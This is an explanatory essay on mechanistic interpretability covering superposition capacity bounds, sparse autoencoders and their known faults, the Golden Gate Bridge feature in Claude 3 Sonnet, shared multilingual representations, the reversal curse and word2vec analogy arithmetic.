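How much room superposition provides depends on how much overlap the network can tolerate. Let ε be the largest cosine allowed between any two directions, ignoring its sign. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard argument based on random vectors. If every entry of a vector is +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen by coin flip, the chance that two such vectors overlap by more than ε is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). Among m vectors there are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair breaks the limit is below m²e^(−dε²/2). This stays below 1 for every m up to

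m = e^(dε²/4)

and a set of that size must therefore exist.

For 4,096 dimensions and a limit of 0.1, the formula gives about 28,000 directions, nearly seven times the number of dimensions. For 12,288 dimensions it gives about 2 × 10¹³, because tripling d cubes the result. The formula is also sensitive to the limit. With 4,096 dimensions and a limit of 0.05, it guarantees only about 13 directions, which is useless because 4,096 perpendicular directions already fit.

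The Welch bound rules out a claim that Beckmann and Queloz repeat from Sanderson (2024), that a space of 100 dimensions easily holds 100,000 vectors at angles of 88 to 92 degrees to each other. The formula doesn't support the claim either, because it guarantees only one direction when d = 100 and ε is about 0.035, the cosine of 88 degrees.

Take m vectors of length one and put the dot product of every pair into a square table. The diagonal entries are all 1, because they compare each vector with itself. Since the vectors lie in d dimensions, the squares of all the entries must add up to at least m²/d. The diagonal contributes m, and the other m(m − 1) entries must supply the rest. Their average square is therefore at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), and the largest overlap c can't be below average:

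c² ≥ (m − d) / (d(m − 1))

In 100 dimensions, this inequality allows at most 113 vectors with every angle between 88 and 92 degrees, so the claim of 100,000 is too high by a factor of almost 900. Only about 27 per cent of random pairs in 100 dimensions fall within that range, so the claim isn't true of typical pairs either. The random construction would need about 38,000 dimensions to guarantee 100,000 vectors at those angles.

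Beckmann and Queloz's broader point, that capacity grows exponentially with dimension, is correct. But the growth is useful only once dε² is large, which at 100 dimensions requires allowing much larger overlaps.

Nearly perpendicular concept directions are therefore weak evidence of anything a network has learned, because random directions are nearly perpendicular too. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Lee and colleagues describe how this weakened an earlier result, which found that the directions for concepts that can vary independently are almost perpendicular. Later researchers pointed out that the same can be true of directions for random concepts.

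### Reading the features back out

The number of features a layer can use depends on how many are active at once, as well as on how many directions fit, because interference from active features adds up. With 28,000 directions and overlaps below 0.1, five active features of strength 1 can add almost 0.5 to the reading of a sixth that is absent. Ten can add almost 1, which is nearly what the absent feature would add if it were present at strength 1.

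Garg and colleagues estimate how many dimensions a layer needs under the linear representation hypothesis. They suppose that the layer stores m features as a weighted sum of directions, that at most k features are active at a time, and that a linear probe must recover every feature to within a fixed error. They prove that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough, and that no arrangement can do much better, because the number must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) × log(m/k).

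With a linear decoder, squaring the total number of features, m, only doubles the dimensions required, while doubling the number active at once, k, roughly quadruples them. The requirement grows with k² because interference from each of the k active features must stay below 1/k of the permitted error, and the dimensions required grow with the inverse square of the overlap allowed between features. A non-linear decoder needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions, so a network can store features linearly even when a linear decoder can't read them.

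Adding a constant and a ReLU to the probe doesn't change the requirement much. A threshold can separate inputs with a feature from inputs without it only if the probe's weighted sum is already higher for every input in the first group than for any in the second. The ReLU in the toy networks removed small errors from the reconstruction, but it can't separate the two groups if their weighted sums overlap.

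Choosing a better reading vector can help, as it did earlier with royalty and formal style. In the tilted example, reading with (0, 1.25, 0) removes the effect of royalty and recovers the queen's 0.125 exactly. Garg and colleagues show that two features can have almost the same direction, as long as each is nearly perpendicular to the other's reading vector. This requires long vectors, because if all the vectors have a length close to one, different features must be nearly perpendicular.

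These proofs concern the worst case, in which every overlap shifts a reading the same way. Random overlaps partly cancel, and in 4,096 dimensions ten active features would typically shift another feature's reading by only about 0.05. A network that tolerates occasional errors could probably hold many more features than the proofs guarantee. The proofs also don't show whether training finds such arrangements, or how a layer with a few thousand neurons would use millions of stored features.

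### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

Superposition makes directions hard to find without labels, because each neuron contributes to many features. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover the directions from activations alone. They train each autoencoder on activation vectors recorded at one layer while the language model processes ordinary text.

The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector, the code:

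z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each entry of the code belongs to one unit of the autoencoder, and most entries should be zero for any given input. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the few units that are active:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the code gives how much of each one to add. For the queen, an ideal code would be 0.825 for royalty, 0.125 for roundness, 0.4 for the third feature and zero for thousands of others. The encoder's weights act as reading directions and the decoder's columns as writing directions, so researchers usually take the decoder's columns to be the features.

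Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first part penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity in the code, and λ sets its weight. Some versions replace the penalty with a rule, such as keeping the k largest entries and setting the others to zero. Without a penalty or rule of this kind, the autoencoder could copy the activation vector into its larger code and learn nothing. Yao and colleagues add that the decoder can undo any invertible mixing of the code, so good reconstruction alone can't identify the features. Sparsity removes most of this freedom but generally not all of it.

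The units start out unlabeled. To label one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and have a language model describe what they have in common. One way to test the description is to give it to a language model along with passages in which certain words are highlighted, and have the model judge which highlighted words activated the unit. The label's AUROC measures how well these judgments separate words that activated the unit from words that didn't. In 2024, researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

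### Splitting and absorption

Two of the known faults of autoencoders concern the boundaries between features. One is splitting, in which a larger autoencoder replaces one unit with several narrower ones. For example, a unit for royalty might become separate units for monarchs, palaces and coronations. The loss does not determine which level of detail the network itself uses.

Absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is more troublesome because it creates exceptions in a feature that otherwise looks sound. Suppose that every queen is royal and that a queen's activation vector is the sum of a royalty direction and a perpendicular queen direction, each with strength 1. Representing the two concepts separately takes two active units and incurs a penalty of 2λ. The autoencoder can instead learn one direction halfway between the two and activate it with strength √2. The reconstruction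 is still perfect, but the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The royalty unit now responds to kings and dukes but not to queens. Someone who read the passages that activate it most strongly would label it "royalty" and have no reason to suspect the exception.

The sparsity penalty therefore favors a wrong answer whenever one feature implies another. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which the right list of directions can be distinguished from its rivals. If the features occur in every combination, any rival list that can't be improved in both size and economy must use at least twice as many features as the right list for some input. This condition fails when one feature implies another, as being a queen implies being royal, and such implications are common among real concepts.

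### Comparisons with random networks and random directions

Sparse autoencoders also find features that look meaningful when there is little meaningful structure to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on the activations of the Pythia language models, which have from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and of copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In the larger models, feature labels for the random copies often had AUROCs similar to those for the trained models. When they instead replaced each token's embedding in a trained model with fresh noise, the AUROCs fell almost to chance.

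A likely reason is that text is already sparse. Any particular word is absent from most sentences, and a random network may preserve enough of this pattern for the autoencoder to recover it. The units for random networks mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while units in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. The autoencoders had therefore picked up an effect of training that the average label score didn't reveal. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract the units are, as well as how easy they are to label.

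In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from known features to test whether sparse autoencoders could recover them. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each example. In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in these activations, which would normally be considered a fairly good reconstruction. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent.

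This test is hard because, with 20 random features active in 100 dimensions, interference typically shifts a reading by about 0.45, nearly half the strength of a feature. Language models have far more dimensions. The task was still possible, since TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the directions when all features were equally common, while the other three recovered almost none. In the realistic version, all four kinds reconstructed the activations about equally well, so the reconstruction score couldn't be used to identify the better method.

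Korznikov and colleagues then turned to Google's Gemma 2 2B and trained autoencoders in which some weights stayed random. One baseline had fixed random decoder directions, another had fixed random encoder weights, and a third could adjust its decoder directions but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These baselines scored nearly as well as ordinary autoencoders:

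| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few units | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third baseline is not completely random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature, whereas about 0.02 would be typical by chance in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The baseline's good scores may therefore partly reflect real learning. Even so, they show that high scores on these four measures are not enough to establish that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

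### Comparisons with simpler methods

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can fit a direction from labelled examples without an autoencoder. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on two sizes of Gemma 2. They took lists of 500 concepts from the labels of existing autoencoder units and had another language model write examples of each. The detection test included deliberately misleading passages, which used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model rated whether the output expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

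Difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts, and it beat the autoencoders at both detection and steering, even though the concepts came from the autoencoders' own lists of labels. *AxBench* doesn't show whether the autoencoders' directions were poor or their labels were wrong, because a good direction with the wrong label would fail both tests. For steering, writing the concept into the prompt worked better than any intervention on the activations, and fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, came second. Korznikov and colleagues also cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study of probes built on autoencoder units, as one of the papers that found poor generalisation across tasks.

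Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that labels were a large part of the problem. They matched autoencoder units to the tags that users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, gave their posts. A unit could receive the tag "baseball" if it was active in most posts with that tag and in few others. They also discarded units that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength separately for each unit. With these changes, autoencoders steered Gemma 2 almost as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, although prompting remained better. They consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because the model was trained to follow instructions.

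Their results make it likely that some units are much better than *AxBench* suggested. But the 50 best matches are concepts that the autoencoder happened to capture well, whereas *AxBench* set the concepts in advance. The procedure also needs labelled data, and anyone with such data can compute a difference in means directly.

The remaining case for sparse autoencoders in 2026 is that they can find features nobody thought to look for. *AxBench* doesn't measure this, because it starts from a list of concepts. Such discoveries are harder to trust after the work on random baselines, because an autoencoder with random parts can also produce plausible labels and good reconstructions. Beckmann and Queloz note that researchers are already proposing remedies for the known faults. One is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which arranges its units in a hierarchy from general to specific, but it was among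 the three designs that recovered less than a tenth of the realistic artificial features. A unit's label, such as "royalty", is best treated as tentative until the unit has been compared, on new text, with a direction fitted from labelled examples.

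## How different descriptions of one thing reach the same direction

"Golden Gate Bridge", "the colored bridge in SF" and the Chinese name 金門大橋 all refer to the same bridge but have almost no tokens in common, and a photograph of it may contain no words at all. If a network has a direction for the bridge, all four inputs should move an activation vector along it. The inputs start as quite different vectors, so the network's layers have to produce this shared direction from them.

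### From tokens to an entity

Suppose the model splits "Golden Gate Bridge" into three tokens, one for each word. No single embedding identifies the bridge, and a token's activations can't reflect later words, so the network doesn't have the whole name until the "Bridge" token.

Early attention layers can copy information from "Golden" and "Gate" into the stream for "Bridge", where an MLP neuron can detect the combination. In an idealised case, the stream has one direction for "Golden", one for "Gate" and one for "Bridge", each with strength 1 if the word occurs in the name. A neuron that adds the three projections, subtracts 2.5 and replaces negative results with zero then gives:

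- Golden Gate Bridge: 1 + 1 + 1 − 2.5 = 0.5
- Golden Gate Park: 1 + 1 + 0 − 2.5 = −0.5, which becomes 0
- Brooklyn Bridge: 0 + 0 + 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, which becomes 0

The neuron's output weights can add the bridge's own direction to the stream. In a real network, superposition probably spreads this computation over many neurons that also respond to other things.

Later MLP layers can respond to the new direction by adding related features, such as San Francisco, orange paint and suspension cables. In 2023, Geva and colleagues found evidence for this sequence in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early language models. At the last token of a subject's name, the early and middle MLP layers added many of the subject's attributes to the stream, not only the one needed to complete the prompt. Attention heads in later layers then copied the needed attribute to the prompt's final token, where the model predicts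 the next word.

The model has to process "the colored bridge in SF" differently from the bridge's full name. At "bridge", it hasn't reached the city yet, so the residual stream can't specify which bridge is meant. Attention has to carry "colored" and "bridge" forward to "SF", and the model has to use context to interpret "SF" as San Francisco rather than science fiction. San Francisco also has the Bay Bridge, so an MLP layer might add the Golden Gate Bridge's direction less strongly than it would for the full name. The neurons that recognise the description may differ from those that recognise the name, but both need to write in the same direction.

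The model needs a third route for the Chinese name, because its early layers have to assemble the name from other tokens. For photographs, many models use a separate image encoder, which turns patches of the picture into vectors that the transformer processes alongside the text. Nothing in the architecture guarantees that these routes lead to the same direction, so the model has to learn each of them during training.

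The last layers must then turn the entity back into the words of one language. The model scores the English "bridge" and the French "pont" against different stored vectors, so a final activation vector that represented only the bridge would not determine which language to use. Researchers can observe part of this process with the logit lens, which applies the final scoring step to the activations of earlier layers. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) describes previous work with this technique, which found that the middle layers favoured English words whatever the language of the text. Words of the required language scored higher only in the very last layers.

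### The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known example of an entity's direction is in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model from March 2024. The largest had about 34 million units, but 65 per cent of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 units were active per token, and they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations.

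One unit in Templeton and colleagues' autoencoder responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations in ordinary text were nearly all on references to the bridge, and it also activated on pictures of it. They had trained the autoencoder only on text, so the training could not have taught the unit to respond to pictures. Text and pictures of the bridge must therefore already have had similar positions along this direction in Claude. However, Templeton and colleagues showed example pictures and did not measure how often pictures of the bridge activated the unit.

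"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports a basic check of whether the unit for the Golden Gate Bridge responds to other languages. The test used the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. In all six sentences, this unit had a higher average activation than any other. Each sentence names the bridge, so the test covers translated names but not indirect descriptions. Beckmann and Queloz add that "the colored bridge in SF" also activates the unit, but a few successes don't establish a success rate. Measuring one would take an unbiased sample of the ways people refer to the bridge, which seems hard to get because anyone writing test sentences will tend to think of the obvious ones.

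### Why responding to the bridge is not enough

All of these tests measure sensitivity, which is how reliably the unit is active when the bridge is present. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, a unit for bridges or for famous landmarks could pass them too. The smallest of the three autoencoders did have units this broad. One was for popular tourist attractions and was active on the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. Another was active on all kinds of transit infrastructure, including bridges, ferries, tunnels and wormholes.

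To rule out such alternatives, researchers also need specificity, which is how reliably the bridge is present when the unit is active. (Statisticians usually call this precision and use "specificity" for a different quantity.) In symbols:

sensitivity = P(unit active | bridge present)

specificity = P(bridge present | unit active)

Suppose 10 out of a million passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge and 990 mention other landmarks. A landmark unit that is active on all 1,000 has a sensitivity of 100 per cent for the bridge but a specificity of 1 per cent. A unit that is active on only the 10 has 100 per cent for both.

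Templeton and colleagues estimated the unit's specificity by collecting about 1,000 of its activations. They had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well the label fitted the text at each one, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The label fitted the text well at all the strong activations but less well at the weak ones, since some came from text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments.

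*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on the paper, objects that most of the text that activates the unit has nothing to do with the bridge, so naming the unit after its strongest activations gives false confidence in the name. This is compatible with the ratings. Suppose the unit is strongly active on 10 passages about the bridge and weakly active on 90 unrelated passages. Its specificity is 10 per cent if every activation counts and 100 per cent if only strong ones do.

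Templeton and colleagues defend the label by arguing that the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. They also observe that rounding weak activations down to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. This is a fair reply, but it narrows the claim, because then only a high value on the direction indicates the bridge. The weak activations may reflect the model's uncertainty, a loose association with the bridge, interference from overlapping directions or a flaw in the autoencoder, and the ratings don't show which.

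Interference is at least plausible, because related units had similar directions. The directions for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, were close to the bridge's direction, while those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further from it. Anthropic's summary of the work lists the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco, among the neighbours.

The same team used a more convincing test for a unit that responded to errors in computer code, choosing inputs that could rule out rival labels one at a time. The unit was active on a Python program that misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". It was also active on similar programs in C and Scheme, so it wasn't specific to Python. It was inactive on the same misspelling in English walking directions, so it wasn't a general typo detector. It was active on division by zero, so it wasn't limited to misspellings.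 Similar tests for the bridge could use the Brooklyn Bridge, a tour of Alcatraz and the Golden Gate in Jerusalem.

### Setting the feature to ten times its maximum

Clamping replaces one unit's activation f with a chosen value c and leaves the rest of the activation vector x unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If the unit's direction is v, then:

x′ = x + (c − f)v

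Ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere, but here the amount depends on how active the unit already was.

Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge unit to ten times its highest recorded activation. When a user asked about its physical form, Claude normally said it was an AI model and had none, but with the clamp it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge and that its physical form was "the iconic bridge itself". According to Anthropic, the altered model mentioned the bridge in answer to almost any query. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version called Golden Gate Claude.

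The experimenters had labelled the unit from text in which it was active, and the label correctly predicted the clamp's effect even in conversations that had nothing to do with the bridge. This is good evidence that later layers use the direction, and that it doesn't merely correlate with mentions of the bridge. The replies named this particular bridge, which also counts against a broader label. When the experimenters clamped the transit unit to five times its maximum, Claude merely mentioned a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have.

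Ten times the maximum is far outside the range of normal use, though. The clamp shows what a very large push along the direction can do, but not how much Claude relied on the direction when it read an ordinary travel guide. The experimenters ran a more balanced test on the code-error unit. When they clamped it to three times its maximum on a correct program, Claude produced an error message. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum on a faulty program, Claude predicted the output the program would have given without the fault.

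It is also unclear how many entities have a direction of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the experimenters found units for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest autoencoder. An autoencoder was more likely to have a unit for a concept if the concept's name occurred often in text. Their results suggest that finding a concept which occurs once in a billion tokens would take an autoencoder with about a billion active units. The missing boroughs may have directions that a larger autoencoder would find, or the model may represent them as combinations of other features. The experimenters point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. Different descriptions of an entity could then lead to the same sum of features even if the entity had no direction of its own.

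### Grammar across 23 languages

Judging how common this kind of sharing is requires looking at more than one unit. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) measured it for concepts such as number, gender and tense. They compared Llama 3 8B, trained on text that was more than 90 per cent English, with Aya 23 8B, a model designed for 23 languages.

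They trained a linear probe on middle-layer activations for each combination of concept and language. One probe might detect the past tense in Turkish. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer of each model and estimated how much each of its units influenced each probe's prediction. They then compared the 32 most influential units for the same concept in different languages.

The overlap, which is the number of units two lists share divided by the number of distinct units across both, reached 50 per cent for some concepts. At that level, two lists of 32 units have about 21 in common. One unit was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Llama and Aya had similar amounts of overlap for most concepts, so this kind of sharing doesn't seem to require a balance of languages in the training text.

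Some overlap would occur even if the units weren't specific to a concept. The sets of multilingual units for different grammatical values, such as the past tense and the plural, overlapped by 13.9 per cent on average. The sets for masculine and singular overlapped by 40.6 per cent, probably because a word like the French "il" marks both. The two kinds of overlap aren't strictly comparable, but these figures suggest that some of the shared units respond to several grammatical concepts.

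Brinkmann and colleagues then removed every unit that was influential in at least two languages and tested the Llama probes again. The probes' performance fell to 61 per cent, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those units lowered it almost as far, to 64 per cent. This makes it unlikely that most of the sharing is between closely related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese.

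Brinkmann and colleagues also tested whether the units affect what Llama writes. They clamped one shared unit while the model translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish, for example to turn a present-tense sentence into a past-tense translation. Clamping a single unit was often enough to make the intended change, and it rarely changed the other grammatical concepts they checked. For some concepts it often failed, and they had to tune the strength for each concept and language. Some units that strongly influenced a probe had little effect on the translations, so the units that help to recognise a grammatical concept may not be the best for producing it.

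### Separating a concept from its language

Dumas and colleagues approached the question without an autoencoder. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. Each prompt for Llama 2 7B contained five worked examples of word translation and then a new word to translate. In one run, the model was translating "book" from German to Italian. In another, it was translating "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the activation vector of the final token, after a single layer, from the first run into the second. The most probable answer depended on the layer:

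| Layer of the copied vector | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese, as without copying |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

The vector therefore specified the output language by layer 12 and the word's meaning a few layers later. But in 2025, Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts in several languages.

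The result doesn't show whether the languages share a concept. The model might have one representation of a book for all languages, which it combines with a separate instruction to answer in Italian. Or it might represent the German, French and Russian words separately and use a different translation route for each pair of languages.

Averaging can distinguish the two. If the vector for a word is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part z_ℓ, its average over k languages is:

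z_C + (1/k) Σ z_ℓ

Averaging a concept's representations across languages keeps the concept part at full strength while blending the language parts. If each language had a separate representation of the concept, the average would be a mixture that the model could not use properly for any translation.

Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for "book" over prompts in which the word was German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian. They inserted the average at the French word for "lemon", in every layer from a chosen one onwards. When they started at any layer up to 15, the model gave the Chinese word for "book", with a higher probability than when they copied activations from a single language. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this improvement. Averaging across languages also helped in Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Aya 23 8B and the larger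 Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 7B also used such averages to write definitions about as good as those it wrote when given the word itself.

This is strong evidence for a shared representation of simple words, because the model had to use the averaged vectors to produce its answer. The evidence for a single direction is weaker, since the experiment copied whole activation vectors and the shared part of "lemon" could be a sum of directions for fruit, yellowness and sourness. The experiment also doesn't show that the shared part is neutral between languages. The averages would also work if the model converted every word into something close to its English equivalent, and the logit lens results hint at some leaning towards English. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple concepts, not ones like "Waldeinsamkeit", a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods.

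In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a longer chain of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and for antonyms were active in all three languages, and together they activated features for largeness. Features specific to each language then converted this into the right word. When the researchers replaced the antonym features with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in all three languages. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. Sharing may therefore increase with scale, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

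An eye feature that Tarng and colleagues described in 2025 probably responds to the widest range of surface forms. Beckmann and Queloz report that it is active on descriptions of eyes in several languages, on the colon in ":)" and the carets in "^_^", and on lines of SVG code, a text format for images, that draw eyes. A colon represents eyes only when it is part of a face, so earlier layers must have used the surrounding characters to interpret it. These examples show that the feature is sensitive to eyes in many forms. To test whether it is also specific to eyes, one could check that it is inactive on the colon in "10:30" and on SVG code that draws car wheels.

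### When the format of a task changes

Changing the format of a task can have more effect than changing its language. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, tested this for relations between words, such as being an antonym. They define a representation f as invariant if

f(t(x)) = f(x)

for every change t to the input x that preserves the concept. The changes they tested were a switch to another language and a switch from open-ended to multiple-choice questions.

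The experimenters gave Llama 3.1 prompts that each contained a few worked examples of a relation, such as "big" and "small", followed by a new word. They used these prompts to compute function vectors, which other researchers had introduced as compact representations of a task. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads that most affect whether the model gives the right answer. Adding the function vector for antonyms to a model's activations can make it answer "slow" when given "fast", without any worked examples.

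Open-ended questions about the same relation gave similar function vectors across languages. Multiple-choice questions gave similar vectors even when the relations differed. The vector for a multiple-choice question about antonyms was closer to the vector for a multiple-choice question about categories than to the vector for an open-ended question about antonyms.

An open-ended question calls for a new word and a multiple-choice question for one of the letters in the prompt, so the attention heads that most affect the answer have to reflect this difference. Including other languages and formats in the search for influential heads hardly helped, because 89 per cent of the top 100 heads stayed the same.

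Opiełka and colleagues therefore looked for heads whose outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation and different for prompts with different relations. They called the sum of the outputs of the best three heads a concept vector. Concept vectors were much more stable than function vectors. Those for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. We should expect some stability, because the heads were selected for this kind of grouping. Prompts that mixed worked examples of two tasks provide better evidence. Adding the concept vector for antonyms made the model more likely to give an antonym, and the effect depended less on the format of the prompts the vector came from than it did for function vectors. But concept vectors worked much less well than function vectors when the prompt contained no examples.

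The concept vector could also indicate the right relation when the model gave a wrong answer. So a network can form similar representations of different versions of a task in its early and middle layers and still fail to use them.

The search failed for the relations "previous" and "next". Some prompts asked for the item before or after another in a familiar list, such as Tuesday after Monday. Others showed a row of words or letters with a star in it and asked for the item just before or after the star. The vectors grouped by the list involved or by whether the items were words or letters, not by relation. A person would see the same relation in both tasks, but this method found no common linear representation of it in Llama 3.1. Opiełka and colleagues connect this to the trouble language models have had with analogies between strings of letters.

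### The reversal curse

Even for one entity in one language, a model can learn to give the description when it sees the name without learning to give the name when it sees the description. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on sentences that named a fictitious person and then described them, for example as the director of a certain film. The models could complete the sentences in that order, but when they were given the description and asked for the name, they almost always failed, and they assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

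The same asymmetry appeared for real people. GPT-4, then the leading model, answered correctly 79 per cent of the time when asked to name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, but only 33 per cent of the time when given the parent's name and asked for the celebrity child.

A simplified model of how MLP layers store facts suggests why. Let k_A be the activation vector for the name, with length one, and let v_B be the vector that makes the description likely to come next. Training on "A is B" adds the following matrix to the layer's weights:

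W = v_B k_Aᵀ

Given the name as input, the layer returns W k_A = v_B (k_A · k_A) = v_B, which is the description. Given the description, whose input vector is k_B, the layer returns v_B (k_A · k_B). This is close to zero when k_A and k_B are nearly perpendicular, and it doesn't contain the name even when they aren't. Recalling the name from the description requires a different matrix, v_A k_Bᵀ, and training on sentences in the original order does little to add it.

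The same models can usually answer the reversed question if "A is B" is in the prompt, because attention can retrieve the name from the earlier text. The reversal curse affects facts that a model has to recall from its weights. The 2023 scores are weak evidence of how well newer models answer questions about famous families, but a fact that occurs in only one order in the training text should still pose the same problem.

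The Golden Gate Bridge largely avoids this problem because its name comes before its description in many texts and after it in many others. The problem is harder to avoid for a village bridge whose name always comes first in the few pages that mention it. The name might evoke the bridge's colour, age and river, while a description giving those details might never move the activations along the same direction as the name.

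## Royalty and the arithmetic of word vectors

The best-known evidence for concept directions is the finding that king − man + woman is close to queen, where each word stands for its vector. It comes from models that predate transformers and give each word one fixed vector.

### Learning a vector from a word's neighbours

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the two models that became known as word2vec. One predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors. The other, skip-gram, predicts the words up to ten places before and after a given word, with more weight on the nearest.

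Calculating a probability for every word in a large vocabulary is slow. A simpler training method, negative sampling, followed in Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. Each word gets two vectors, a word vector for when it is the input and a context vector for when it is a neighbour. Suppose the training text contains "the queen left her throne". The model pairs "queen" with its real neighbour "throne" and with k random words, such as "gravel", and adjusts the vectors to increase

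log σ(q·c) + Σ log σ(−q·r)

where q is the word vector of "queen", c is the context vector of "throne", r stands for the context vector of each random word, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The first term grows when q and c have a larger dot product, and the second grows when q and the random words have smaller ones. Over billions of words, this gives similar vectors to words that keep similar company. Researchers usually discard the context vectors after training.

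### The analogy test

To test the word vectors, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about grammar, in 14 categories. An example is "Which word is to Oslo as Greece is to Athens?" The method computes Greece − Athens + Oslo and answers with the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Only the exact word counts as correct, not a synonym, and guessing from the vocabulary of 82,000 words would score almost zero. Skip-gram vectors trained on 320 million words gave the right answer to 55 per cent of the questions about meaning and 59 per cent of those about grammar, compared with 9 and 36 per cent for an older recurrent network.

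The king and queen example comes from an earlier paper that Mikolov and colleagues cite. Two invented axes are enough to show how it works. Let the first entry be royalty and the second be gender, with 1 for male and −1 for female:

- king = (1, 1)
- queen = (1, −1)
- man = (0, 1)
- woman = (0, −1)

Then:

king − man + woman = (1, 1) − (0, 1) + (0, −1) = (1, −1) = queen

The equation changes gender and keeps royalty fixed, although people often cite it as evidence that the model represents royalty. Woman − man is (0, −2), so adding it to "king" changes his gender and leaves his royalty at 1. Adding the royalty offset, (1, 0), turns man into king and woman into queen. The four words form a parallelogram, with gender along one pair of sides and royalty along the other. If the equation holds exactly, king − man must equal queen − woman.

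Two equal offsets are not much evidence for a general royalty direction, though. If the direction is general, the same offset should also lead from boy to prince and from house to palace. The test set has a category for male and female pairs such as brother and sister but none for pairs such as man and king, so a high score on it is little evidence for a royalty direction.

### Without the exclusion rule, the answer is usually "king"

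The search for the closest word excludes the three words in the question, and the method depends on this exclusion. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the test without it. In 93 per cent of cases, the closest word was the one that the offset had been added to ("king" in the royal example). In another 5 per cent, it was the word that corresponds to "woman".

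Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found a smaller but still large effect with vectors trained on Google News. When they allowed the input words as answers, accuracy fell from 74 to 21 per cent, and the method completed "man is to king as woman is to" with "king". Excluding the input words had also distorted research on bias. In a well-known example, word vectors complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "nurse", but the software could not have answered "doctor". When Nissim and colleagues allowed that answer, the standard method gave it.

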